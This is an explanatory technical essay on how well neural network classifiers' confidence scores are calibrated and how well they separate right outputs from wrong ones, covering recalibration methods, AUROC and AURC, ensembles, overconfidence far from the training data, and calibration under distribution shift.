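Temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% without changing any labels. Histogram binning also did well on ECE but raised the share of wrong labels by 7 percentage points. Matrix scaling, which lets every logit influence every other, did more harm than good. For 100 classes it has to fit 10,100 numbers, about twice the number of held-out images. Temperature scaling fits only one, and its success suggests that the network's main fault was fairly uniform overconfidence.

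Kumar and colleagues' experiment with finer bins means that ECE figures published after scaling, including very low ones, probably understate miscalibration. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers and found that some newer families, including Vision Transformers, were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks, both before and after temperature scaling. The ECE of 16.53% therefore describes one older network and doesn't indicate how well a current classifier will be calibrated.

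Temperature scaling is also no longer the best choice in general. CalArena covers nearly 2,000 combinations of model and dataset, and scores each method by the share of its competitors it beats. On image classifiers with several classes, leaving the outputs uncorrected beat fewer than 20% of the alternatives. Structured matrix scaling, a version of matrix scaling that penalizes extra complexity according to the amount of data, did best, at close to 95%. Ordinary matrix scaling barely improved on temperature scaling, and Berta and colleagues attribute its failure to poor control of its flexibility. For older kinds of model on two-class tabular data, no method consistently improved on the uncorrected outputs.

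The best recalibration method can depend on the model. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) examined five classifiers that predict which telephone customers will leave. Isotonic regression was best for four of them, and temperature scaling failed where the training method had pushed the probabilities into two clusters. The classifiers were ensembles of decision trees, so the finding may not apply to neural networks, but it is a reason to compare methods on one's own held-out data before adopting a default.

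Recalibration also depends on the labels used to fit it. When people disagree about a case, as the raters of the lung nodules did, a single recorded label hides the disagreement. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) fitted temperatures on single labels and compared the results with the spread of answers from many human labellers. A calibration gap remained in all nine combinations of model and data, and was about thirty times larger for language than for images. Isotonic regression left the same pattern. The models were small by current standards, and their accuracy on one dataset was near chance, so the evidence from that dataset is weak. Recalibration can also fail when new cases differ from the held-out cases used to fit it.

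### Recalibrating classifier B

Temperature scaling is a poor fix for B. If B's task has two classes, the temperature with the lowest log loss is about 1.5, which changes the confidences from 0.98 and 0.70 to about 0.93 and 0.64. ECE improves from 0.072 to 0.045 because the larger group's confidence is now close to its accuracy. But the low-confidence group was already underconfident, and its gap grows from 12 to 18 points. A single temperature either lowers all of B's confidences or raises them all, and B needs lower confidence in one group and higher confidence in the other. Isotonic regression could make both changes, given enough data. Platt scaling could too, if the engineer used it to predict whether B's label is right instead of which class is correct.

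Perfect recalibration would change B's confidences to 0.92 and 0.82 and reduce its calibration error to zero. Its Brier score would then be 0.0884, compared with 0.0644 for classifier A, whose confidences of 0.98 and 0.58 are equally accurate. The remaining difference is entirely due to resolution, which recalibration cannot add, and B's 640 confident errors would still be in the higher-confidence group. But the office would have an accurate figure to act on. If it required a confidence of at least 0.95 for acceptance, it would have accepted 8,000 of B's original outputs, including the 640 errors, but would accept none after recalibration.

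## Separating right outputs from wrong ones

Perfect recalibration leaves B's 640 confident errors in place because B has poor separation. Separation is how well confidence ranks right outputs above wrong ones, regardless of the confidence values themselves.

Suppose a third classifier, C, is also 90% accurate and gives every output a confidence of 0.90. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't separate right outputs from wrong ones, so an office would have to choose cases for review at random.

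A poorly calibrated model can also be good at separating right outputs from wrong ones. In *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) simulated 10,000 outputs whose chances of being right were spread evenly between 0 and 1. One model used each output's true chance as its confidence. A second model squeezed those chances into the range from 0.9 to 1, so an output with a 50% chance of being right had a confidence of 0.95. The first model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02 and the second an ECE of 0.45, but they ranked the outputs identically, so they were equally good at finding errors.

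### What the recalibrated numbers are good for

B's original confidence of 0.98 implied 160 errors among the 8,000 accepted outputs. The recalibrated 0.92 implies 640, which is correct. With calibrated confidences, an office can estimate, before anyone checks a case, how many errors it is accepting by adding up $1 - c$ over the accepted outputs.

Suppose the office wants an error rate of about 2%. According to the recalibrated figures, no threshold short of full review would meet that target. The office could instead review some of the accepted cases at random. But with a reviewer who catches 90% of errors, it would need about 6,600 reviews beyond the first 2,000 to leave 200 errors in the whole set. With the uncalibrated 0.98, the office would have believed it had already met the target.

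In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that an office doesn't need calibration to choose a threshold. It can sort labelled cases by raw score and find the score above which, say, only 5% of outputs are wrong. They tried this on CIFAR-100 with a target error rate of 15%. The thresholds worked well on new images from the same source, but the error rate began to exceed the target when the images were corrupted. The argument is sound, though recalibration needs labelled cases too, so skipping it saves little work. Calibrated numbers are more useful when people read them directly, or when the office often changes its target.

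### AUROC for error detection

The most common measure of separation is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible threshold, the curve plots the share of right outputs accepted against the share of wrong outputs accepted. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen right output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half:

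$$\text{AUROC} = \mathbb{P}(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{P}(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}}).$$

For classifier A, 87.1% of the right outputs are in the high-confidence group and 84% of the wrong ones are in the low-confidence group. If we pair each right output with each wrong one, the right output has the higher confidence in $0.871 \times 0.84$, or 73.2%, of pairs. Another 24.8% of pairs tie, and ties count as half, so the AUROC is $0.732 + 0.124 = 0.86$. For B, the right output has the higher confidence in only 29.4% of pairs and 58.9% tie, so the AUROC is 0.59. C has an AUROC of 0.50, the same as a random order. Medical papers often report an AUROC for the diagnosis itself, which measures how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones and has no fixed relation to these figures.

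### Selective classification and the risk–coverage curve

An office can't learn from AUROC how many errors it will accept. Selective classification is the formal theory of that question, and it goes back to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines a selective classifier as a pair $(h, g)$, in which $h$ assigns the label and $g$ assigns a score. In threshold review, for example, the score is the softmax confidence, but $g$ can be anything that ranks outputs. As the threshold rises, coverage falls, and the error rate among the accepted outputs, called the selective risk, should fall with it. A risk–coverage curve plots this risk against coverage, and the area under it (AURC) is the average risk over all coverages, so lower is better.

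| | A | B | C (always 0.90) | Perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at 80% coverage | 2% | 8% | 10% | 0% |
| Risk at 100% coverage | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| AURC | 0.028 | 0.082 | 0.100 | 0.005 |

The last column is for a classifier that is also 90% accurate but ranks every right output above every wrong one. It can accept 90% of cases without an error. Its AURC is still slightly above zero, because at full coverage it has to accept its errors too. (The AURC figures for A and B join the known points of the curve with straight lines.)

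### How these measures can mislead

A classifier's AUROC can improve when it makes more mistakes. Suppose a new training method makes A wrong on 500 more of the cases it sends to review and changes nothing else. Its accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, and the residual errors after review rise from 244 to 294. But its AUROC rises from 0.86 to 0.91, because the added errors all have low confidence and are easy to find. AURC correctly gets worse, rising from 0.028 to 0.033.

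Jaeger and colleagues found a real case of this conflict. ConfidNet is a small network added to a trained classifier that learns to estimate the probability the classifier assigned to the true class. Its developers had reported that it achieved a better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network many times with random parts switched off and averages the probabilities. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that result. But dropout also made the classifier more accurate, and its AURC on CIFAR-100 was better, at 0.067 compared with 0.073 for ConfidNet. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend AURC as the main measure.

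Bernhardt and colleagues prefer AUROC for the opposite reason. A group of networks is usually more accurate than a single one, so its risk–coverage curve will be lower even if its confidence is no better at finding errors. Both arguments seem right for different purposes. Someone choosing between complete systems cares about the errors that get through, whether the classifier or its confidence score accounts for the difference. Someone comparing confidence scores should hold the classifier fixed, as Bernhardt and colleagues did where they could, and then AUROC is a fair test. A compromise, excess AURC, subtracts from AURC the area for a perfect ranking at the same accuracy, which leaves 0.023 for A and 0.077 for B.

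AURC also gives a lot of weight to very low coverage, where one wrong output among the ten most confident makes the risk 10%. Rabanser and Papernot mention a 2024 alternative that reduces this weight by multiplying the risk by the coverage. An office that has to accept about 80% of its cases has little reason to care about the risk at 5% coverage, and would do better to read the risk from the curve at about 80%.

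Rounding can spoil a ranking of outputs by confidence. When one logit is far above the rest, the computer rounds the softmax probability to exactly 1, so all such outputs tie. In Jaeger and colleagues' tests of a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10, this happened to 82% of outputs at the usual 32-bit precision. The AUROC was 0.86 with 32 bits and 0.95 when they computed the same probabilities with 64 bits. Reviewers lose the same information if their screen shows "100%" beside most outputs.

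### Plain softmax and its rivals

Many researchers have proposed replacements for the softmax confidence. Jaeger and colleagues complain that four research communities share the stated aim of catching a classifier's failures but use tests that hardly overlap. Some test only on data like the training data. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the training data, usually test only on images from new classes. A method then gets credit for detecting an unusual image even if the classifier labels it correctly, and no credit for catching an error on an ordinary image.

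For their own benchmark, they scored every method by AURC on the same classifiers, using six image collections that included wildlife camera pictures, tissue slides and house numbers. They tested the methods on ordinary images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes (such as a new breed of a known animal) and entirely new classes. Softmax confidence, either plain or averaged over dropout runs, was best or close to best everywhere except on new classes. With a convolutional network on ordinary wildlife pictures, for example, the plain version had an AURC of 0.062, the averaged version 0.053 and ConfidNet 0.143.

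The specialized methods had an advantage on new classes, especially ones unrelated to the original task. One of them measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. With a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-100, it had an AURC of 0.222 when the test included unrelated photographs, compared with 0.255 for plain softmax. But on unfamiliar subtypes of the known classes, its AURC was 0.158, compared with 0.070 for softmax.

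Bernhardt and colleagues reached a similar conclusion on six medical image collections, where none of the other scores they tested consistently beat softmax. The AUROC for error detection was above 0.75 on all six, so confidence helped identify errors in every collection, but in most of them, keeping false alarms to a tolerable rate still meant missing a high share of errors. Softmax was hard to beat in these benchmarks, which date from 2022 and used fairly small networks. A developer who offers something more elaborate should have to show that it does better on the office's own cases.

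### Where the gap comes from

Rabanser and Papernot ask what stands between a real classifier and a perfect ranking. If the classifier's overall accuracy is $a$, a perfect ranking would give an accuracy among accepted outputs of

$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a,c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a,\\ a/c & \text{if } c > a,\end{cases}$$

at coverage $c$. The selective classification gap $\Delta(c)$ is the difference between this figure and the accuracy the classifier actually achieves. At 80% coverage the gap is 2 percentage points for A and 8 for B. They prove that the gap measured on a test set is, with high probability, no larger than the sum of five terms:

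$$\hat\Delta(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}.$$

The Bayes term is the error that even the best possible classifier would make on the accepted cases, because the input doesn't fully determine the label. A scan on which experts split evenly would add to it. Rabanser and Papernot studied this term using an artificial task with two crescents of points, and the gap widened as they blurred the crescents into each other.

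The approximation term covers avoidable errors, where the input determines the label, or at least favors one, but the classifier is too limited to have learned the rule. In the crescent task, a simple linear model had a larger gap than a small neural network. Larger networks also had smaller gaps on CIFAR-100.

The ranking term is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. Let $\eta_h(x)$ be the true probability that the classifier is right on input $x$. If $A_c$ is the set it accepts and $A_c^\star$ is the equally large set with the highest values of $\eta_h$, then

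$$\varepsilon_{\text{rank}} = \mathbb{E}[\eta_h(X) \mid X \in A_c^\star] - \mathbb{E}[\eta_h(X) \mid X \in A_c].$$

This is zero if no other choice of cases would have been better on average.

The statistical term accounts for chance variation in a finite test set. It shrinks with the square root of the number of test cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. The last term covers practical faults, mainly distribution shift and training that stopped short of the best solution.

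The sum is an upper bound, so the terms may add up to more than the observed gap. The terms also affect one another. For example, a larger network can improve both the labels and the ranking. The bound therefore doesn't show exactly what caused each error.

The earlier measures can't determine the size of B's ranking term, because ECE, AUROC and AURC are the same whether it is zero or the whole 8 points. The term is zero if every case in B's accepted group has a true 92% chance of a right label and every case in the other group has an 82% chance. B's ranking is then already the best possible for that classifier, and no new confidence score could help. The term is the whole 8 points if each input fully determines whether B gets it right, because a better score could then in principle find all 640 errors.

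One way to test whether a classifier's confidence scores could better separate right labels from wrong ones is to train a second model to predict, from the input or the classifier's features, whether each label is right. If the second model separates them better than the classifier's confidence does, its predictions are a better score for choosing what to review. If it doesn't, there is probably little room for improvement, at least with the available information and training methods.

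### Why rescaling cannot change a ranking

Recalibration that replaces each confidence $s$ with $\phi(s)$, where $\phi$ is strictly increasing, keeps outputs in the same order, so it does not change AUROC or the risk–coverage curve. Two-class temperature scaling is one example.

Isotonic regression and histogram binning are partial exceptions because they create ties, and an office has to choose among tied outputs at random. Rabanser and Papernot cite 2024 work by Le-Coz and colleagues in which histogram binning consistently lowered AUROC, and they advise against it for selective classification.

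Temperature scaling is a partial exception when there are three or more classes, because the confidence depends on all the logits, not only the largest. In Rabanser and Papernot's example, one input has logits of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3.

| Temperature | Confidence on first input | Confidence on second input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.576 | 0.512 |
| 3 | 0.411 | 0.428 |

The first input has two moderate rivals to the winning class, and the second has one strong rival and one weak one. A higher temperature strengthens moderate rivals more than one already nearly level with the winner, so the order of the two inputs changes.

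Rabanser and Papernot consider such swaps very rare, because the two confidences are equal only at isolated temperatures. This seems to understate how often swaps happen, since a pair changes order whenever the temperature at which its confidences are equal lies between 1 and the fitted temperature. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, measured the net effect on three networks and two datasets. Temperature scaling lowered AUROC by between 0.2 and 1.8 percentage points. Even the best temperature, chosen using the test answers, raised AUROC by less than a quarter of a point. Other researchers have found small improvements, so temperature scaling can raise or lower AUROC, but the effect is too small to fix a classifier like B.

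### Training methods that improve calibration and blur the ranking

Some methods aim to improve the network's confidence estimates during training. Label smoothing lowers the target probability for the recorded class from 1 to, say, 0.9 and divides the rest among the other classes. Mixup trains the network on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportions. Focal loss reduces the weight of examples on which the network already gives the correct class a high probability, so training pushes that probability less strongly toward 1.

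In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues tested whether these methods also help find errors. With a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, mixup reduced ECE from 4.14% to 2.97%, and focal loss reduced it to 1.60%. None of the three methods improved AUROC, and label smoothing lowered it substantially.

| Training method | AUROC | AURC | Wrong outputs accepted when 95% of right ones are |
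|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.908 | 0.010 | 45.0% |
| Focal loss | 0.907 | 0.011 | 45.9% |
| Mixup | 0.869 | 0.015 | 41.2% |
| Label smoothing | 0.819 | 0.025 | 44.8% |

Zhu and colleagues explain the result by noting that the best ranking separates right outputs from wrong ones, while the best ECE only requires them to be mixed in the correct proportions, so that a group at 0.80 confidence contains one wrong output for every four right ones. A method that lowers confidence on all examples can achieve that mixture by reducing confidence in right outputs, but it then loses information about which examples were hard. In their ResNet, label smoothing increased the overlap between the confidences of right and wrong outputs.

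The evidence is not equally strong against all three methods. The difference for focal loss is well within the variation between training runs, though focal loss did a little worse than standard training on most of the other networks. The last column shows that an office that accepts nearly all the right outputs would let through slightly fewer errors with mixup than with standard training. Mixup therefore does harm mostly at stricter thresholds, where an office accepts only the outputs it has most reason to trust, and more of those are wrong than with standard training.

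The 2024 paper uses the term "grouping loss" for the avoidable loss that remains after perfect recalibration. It arises when outputs with the same confidence have different true chances of being right.

### When calibration does help

Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, replied that the right kind of calibration can improve error detection. They pointed out that many methods assume a network is overconfident, and can worsen calibration for classes on which it is underconfident. They start from an ordinary temperature and adjust it for each class, raising it for overconfident classes and lowering it for underconfident ones.

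A correction that takes the class into account can change the ranking, because two classes can differ in accuracy at the same confidence, just as scans from two hospitals can. Any function of the confidence alone leaves their outputs tied. The correction uses the class as extra information, so it can lower the confidence of the less accurate class, and the office will then review those outputs first.

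On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller set of photographs in 200 classes, Ao and colleagues removed the least certain outputs step by step and measured the accuracy of the rest. Their class-wise method and ordinary temperature scaling both beat the uncalibrated network. Label smoothing started with the highest accuracy but fell behind after they removed only 5% of the outputs, which supports Zhu and colleagues' warning about it. The gain from ordinary temperature scaling conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' results, possibly because Ao and colleagues ranked outputs by entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are, and temperature affects that ranking differently.

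The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Zhu and colleagues say that ECE can improve without error detection getting worse. Calibration within ever finer groups gradually becomes separation, because outputs with the same confidence must then also have the same true chance of being right. ECE measures calibration averaged over all outputs, which doesn't require that.

### Deep ensembles

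A deep ensemble is a set of networks, often five, trained on the same task from different random starting points. The ensemble averages their probabilities and outputs the class with the highest average. The networks learn somewhat different rules, so they tend to agree on easy inputs and disagree on some inputs where one of them is wrong.

Suppose a single network gives two photographs the label "cat" at 95%. On the first, the five networks in an ensemble give "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.93, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.97, which average 0.95. On the second, they give 0.95, 0.90, 0.15, 0.92 and 0.08, which average 0.60, so the second photograph goes to review. Rescaling the single network's confidence could not have separated the photographs, because it was the same for both.

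The evidence is mixed on whether ensembles improve the ranking in practice. Rabanser and Papernot compared four approaches on CIFAR-100 with three kinds of network. Ensembles of five narrowed the gap the most, while temperature scaling improved ECE but left the gap almost unchanged. In Bernhardt and colleagues' medical tests, ensembles of three raised accuracy (from 66.3% to 68.2% on images of kidney cells, for example) but didn't consistently improve AUROC for error detection.

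The smaller ensembles and the choice of measure may each explain part of the difference. An ensemble also corrects some of the errors on which its members disagree, which would have been the easiest to find. The remaining errors are more often shared by all the members, and averaging does not lower the confidence on those. An office would still benefit from having fewer errors in total, but it would have to run every case through several networks.

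### Training for flat minima

Zhu and colleagues looked for an improvement that needs only one network at the end. A trained network is at a flat minimum if slight changes to its weights, the internal numbers in its formula, keep its loss on the training examples small, and at a sharp minimum if they raise the loss quickly. They reasoned that an output that is right by a wide margin over the other classes should stay right under such changes, so searching for flat minima should favor wide margins on right outputs and leave wrong ones closer to the boundary between classes.

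They used two existing methods, which can be combined. Stochastic weight averaging averages the weights from several points late in training. Sharpness-aware minimization finds nearby weights where the loss is especially high at each step, then updates the model's weights to reduce the loss there.

Both flat-minimum methods changed the ranking, because they produce a different network with different logits for each input. On CIFAR-10 with the 110-layer ResNet, combining them raised AUROC from 0.908 to 0.938 and reduced ECE from 4.14% to 0.50%. On CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC from 0.850 to 0.872. Zhu and colleagues also found that AUROC fell in the last phase of standard training while accuracy kept improving, and that both methods largely prevented this drop in AUROC.

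The link between flatness and separation is a plausible explanation but not yet an established one, and the experiments used small photographs. The gain for a reviewer is also modest. On CIFAR-10, a threshold that accepts 95% of the right outputs also accepted 45% of the wrong ones with standard training and 39.5% with the combined method.

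## Why neural networks are confident when they are wrong

Neural networks give high confidence to wrong labels for several reasons, and the best understood is how engineers train them. An optimizer adjusts the network's weights to lower the log loss on the training examples. Once a large network classifies nearly all of those examples correctly, the optimizer can lower the loss much further only by raising the network's confidence in labels that are already right.

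For a training example whose correct class is $y$, let $m_j = z_y - z_j$ be the margin by which the correct class's logit beats that of class $j$. The log loss on that example is

$$\ln\Bigl(1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{-m_j}\Bigr).$$

When a network classifies a training example correctly, the correct class's logit is larger than every other logit. Doubling all the logits doubles these margins and lowers the loss, and doubling them again lowers it further. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so nothing in these examples stops the optimizer from increasing the logits.

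The same doubling also raises the network's confidence in wrong labels on new cases. Suppose a two-class network labels all its training examples and 90% of new cases correctly, with the same confidence in every label.

| Confidence | Log loss on training examples | Log loss on new cases | Errors on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.470 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.692 | 10% |

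The network was calibrated at 0.90, and everything after that made its probabilities worse. An engineer who watched only the first two columns would still see steady progress.

### Larger networks and longer training

Guo and colleagues recorded this kind of overfitting in a 110-layer ResNet as it trained on CIFAR-100. After 250 passes through the data, they cut the optimizer's step size tenfold, and both the error rate and the log loss on test images dropped immediately. The test log loss then rose again, while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network was labeling more images correctly, but the growing penalties on its remaining errors outweighed that gain.

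Stopping training at the lowest test log loss would have given better probabilities but about two more errors per hundred images. Recalibration can repair the probabilities afterwards, so it usually makes sense to keep training. The choice is less obvious for an office that relies on ranking predictions by confidence, because Zhu and colleagues found that the separation between correct and wrong predictions also got worse late in training.

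In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues found that on CIFAR-100, a 5-layer network of an older design still had an average confidence close to its accuracy, but the 110-layer ResNet was far too confident. To see what had changed, they varied four features of network design.

Adding layers, or adding filters (pattern detectors) to each layer, tended to reduce the error rate but substantially increased expected calibration error (ECE). Batch normalization, which makes deep networks easier to train by rescaling their internal signals during training, made a 6-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Engineers had also come to use less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Increasing this penalty improved calibration, even well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

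These are correlations, and Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality. The weight decay result fits the account above best, since large weights help produce large logits. Guo and colleagues found it difficult to say how batch normalization affects the final probabilities.

Later experiments by Minderer and colleagues support the idea that long training matters. They trained one large ResNet for more steps on a general image collection before adapting it to ImageNet. Its error rate fell from 23.2% to 17.6%, but its ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.028. Enlarging the collection had no such effect on a smaller ResNet, whose ECE after temperature scaling stayed between 0.018 and 0.019 whether the collection had 1.3 million images or 300 million.

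Overfitting by large networks can't fully explain overconfidence. Lane describes a proof by Bai and colleagues that logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, is inherently overconfident even with a large dataset and few parameters. More data may not fix overconfidence in larger models either. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) reports on a text classifier whose average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 4.8 percentage points when trained on 5% of the data and by 6.6 points when trained on all of it. These gaps remained after temperature scaling, although only 14 examples were available to fit the temperatures at the smallest size. A much simpler classifier based on short word sequences was worse calibrated, with an ECE of 12.3% at the smaller size and 15.9% at the larger.

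A single temperature removed most of the 110-layer ResNet's overconfidence, but only on images like its training images. Networks are sometimes also confidently wrong on inputs that are nothing like their training data.

### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a very common type of network becomes almost certain of its label as an input moves far enough from the training data. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. A network that combines it with weighted sums divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, the logit for label $k$ is a linear function of the input, $f_k(x) = v_k \cdot x + a_k$.

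Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, so that it moves outward in a straight line. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one can never come back to it. There are only finitely many regions, so the line must eventually enter one and stay there. In that last region, the gap between the winning class $k$ and a rival $j$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j).$$

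The first part grows in proportion to $\alpha$ and the second is constant, so the gap grows without limit and the softmax confidence approaches 1. With two classes and a gap of $\alpha$, the confidence is 73% at $\alpha = 1$, 99.3% at $\alpha = 5$ and 99.995% at $\alpha = 10$. The theorem holds for almost every direction unless two classes have the same $v$ within a region, which would be very unusual in a trained network.

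Temperature scaling can't prevent this. A temperature of 2 halves every gap between logits, so the input only has to move about twice as far to reach the same confidence. A review threshold won't catch these inputs either, because their confidence exceeds any threshold an office might set. But the problem depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues also proved that in a radial basis function network, whose features fade with distance from the training examples, the confidence approaches $1/K$ for $K$ classes.

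The theorem doesn't strictly apply to photographs, because pixel values have a limited range and an image can't be scaled up forever. Hein and colleagues therefore tested what happens in practice by multiplying images of random noise until a network gave them 99.9% confidence. The typical factor was only 1.5 for networks trained on handwritten digits, and 8.1 for those trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Many of the resulting images had pixel values outside the allowed range, but when Hein and colleagues clipped the values to that range, at least 98.7% of the images still had a confidence above 95% on each of four datasets.

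A network can be confident even about real photographs that belong to none of its classes. One network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images and 80% on photographs of house numbers. The lower average gives some warning, but a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

As a remedy, Hein and colleagues also trained the network to assign equal probabilities to all classes when shown noise images. At each step, they searched near a noise image for the version that the network classified most confidently and trained on that. The share of house-number images the network accepted fell from 78% to 12%, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not suffer. But it accepted 71% of images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes but photographs in a similar style, with or without the extra training.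 This harder case is probably more common in an office, where a misplaced document still resembles the ones that belong.

### Images that look like nothing

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced the best-known pictures of this failure in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. Their program started with random images, changed them at random, and kept the versions that a network assigned to some class with the highest confidence. In fewer than 50 rounds, it found images that look nothing like digits but that a digit-reading network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. The researchers had hoped the images would be recognizable.

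Networks trained on ImageNet were harder to fool with noise. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence across the 1,000 classes was about 22%, although 45 classes reached 99%. When the program built its images from regular patterns instead of separate pixels, the median rose to 88% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these images contain a fragment of the object the network predicted. The "baseball" has red stitching on a white background, and the "remote control" is a grid of buttons.

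Nguyen and colleagues' leading hypothesis is that a classifier needs to learn only what distinguishes one class from the others. It divides up the whole space of possible images, so the region it assigns to "baseball" can be far larger than the part that photographs of baseballs occupy. An image deep inside that region, far from the boundary with any other class, gets high confidence even if it looks nothing like a baseball.

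Softmax makes this worse because it leaves no probability for "none of these". Suppose the logits for three classes are −20, −28 and −29. Such low values might be a sign that the input matches none of the classes, but softmax still gives the first class a probability of 99.95%. This confidence doesn't include an estimate of how likely such an input was to occur. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a model that estimated this could lower its confidence on strange inputs, but no such model at the time could handle images as varied as ImageNet's.

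Adding the fooling images to the training data as a class of their own cut the median confidence of new fooling images from 88% to 12% for ImageNet. For digits it didn't help, even after 15 rounds of retraining. Averaging three networks of different designs was only a partial defense, since the program still found images with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

The networks in these experiments are old, and the images came from a deliberate search, so the results don't show how often a camera or scanner would produce such an input by accident. The results matter more where someone could gain from an error, for example by getting past a security camera.

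### Ordinary changes in the data

In everyday use, inputs usually differ from the training data because the camera is older, the weather is worse or the vocabulary has changed, not because they are noise or fabrications. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how reliable confidence remains under such distribution shift. They trained one ResNet on CIFAR-10 and another on ImageNet, then tested them on images with 16 kinds of damage, such as blur and fog, at five levels of intensity. They also tested a network that predicts clicks on online advertisements, replacing some of the codes in its data at random to imitate product and customer codes being added and dropped.

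The table gives the ECE for three of the methods compared. For each dataset, a quarter of the damaged versions had an ECE at or above the upper quartile.

| | Plain softmax | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
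| Ad clicks, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Ad clicks, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling fitted on clean images still helped with damaged ones, but much less as the damage became severe, and on the advertising data it did harm. Ensembles were clearly the best of the three on images, and most of their benefit came from the first five networks. Widening a single network did not have the same effect, so the benefit doesn't come simply from having more weights. On the advertising data, ensembles did not improve ECE, although their Brier scores were better at most levels of shift.

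Recalibration falls short here because accuracy usually drops faster than confidence. Suppose a recalibrated network's accuracy and average confidence are both 90% on clear photographs, but on foggy ones its accuracy falls to 60% and its confidence only to 80%. A temperature high enough to lower its confidence to 60% on foggy photographs would make it underconfident on clear ones. The engineer also has to choose the temperature before knowing how much fog there will be.

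Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria, then tested them on a mix that also included sequences from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the outputs with a confidence of 0.90 or more were right, so an office that accepted labels at that threshold would have gotten over a third of them wrong. The error rate depends on how many of the sequences come from unfamiliar bacteria, which an office would rarely know.

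### Confident failures in medical images

Medical images shift when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to see different patients. Bungert and colleagues compared several confidence scores on four biomedical tasks under different kinds of shift, and none reliably prevented silent failures. They concluded that developers need to look at the images behind the failures, and built a tool that groups images by their features to help. They found one skin lesion far inside the "benign" group. If its recorded label is correct, the lesion is an ordinary image that lies deep in the wrong region, like Nguyen and colleagues' baseball, and no confidence threshold would have caught it.

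In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) examined which precautions help keep networks calibrated when the data change. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts in the data, including mammograms from a different scanner, chest X-rays from a different group of patients and tissue slides with a different stain. Networks that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, were consistently better calibrated than networks trained from scratch.

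For single networks, Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures to the held-out images used for recalibration, about one for every ten originals. This simple change improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, including mammograms, even though the textures had nothing to do with the tasks. The unrelated images probably push the fitted correction toward lower confidence in general, which would also explain why calibration on familiar images got worse in several of the tasks. With ensembles, the textures often made calibration worse, and the best approach was to apply ordinary temperature scaling to each member before averaging.

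### Are newer image classifiers still overconfident?

Guo and colleagues' results suggested that networks would become less well calibrated as they grew larger and more accurate. The main evidence against this trend is Minderer and colleagues' comparison of older and newer network families. The two best-calibrated families, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, do not use convolutions, the sliding pattern detectors in a ResNet, and their calibration worsened more slowly as images became more damaged. Within most families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on clean images but better calibrated on badly damaged ones. Neither size nor the amount of earlier training explained the differences between families, so Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture is the cause.

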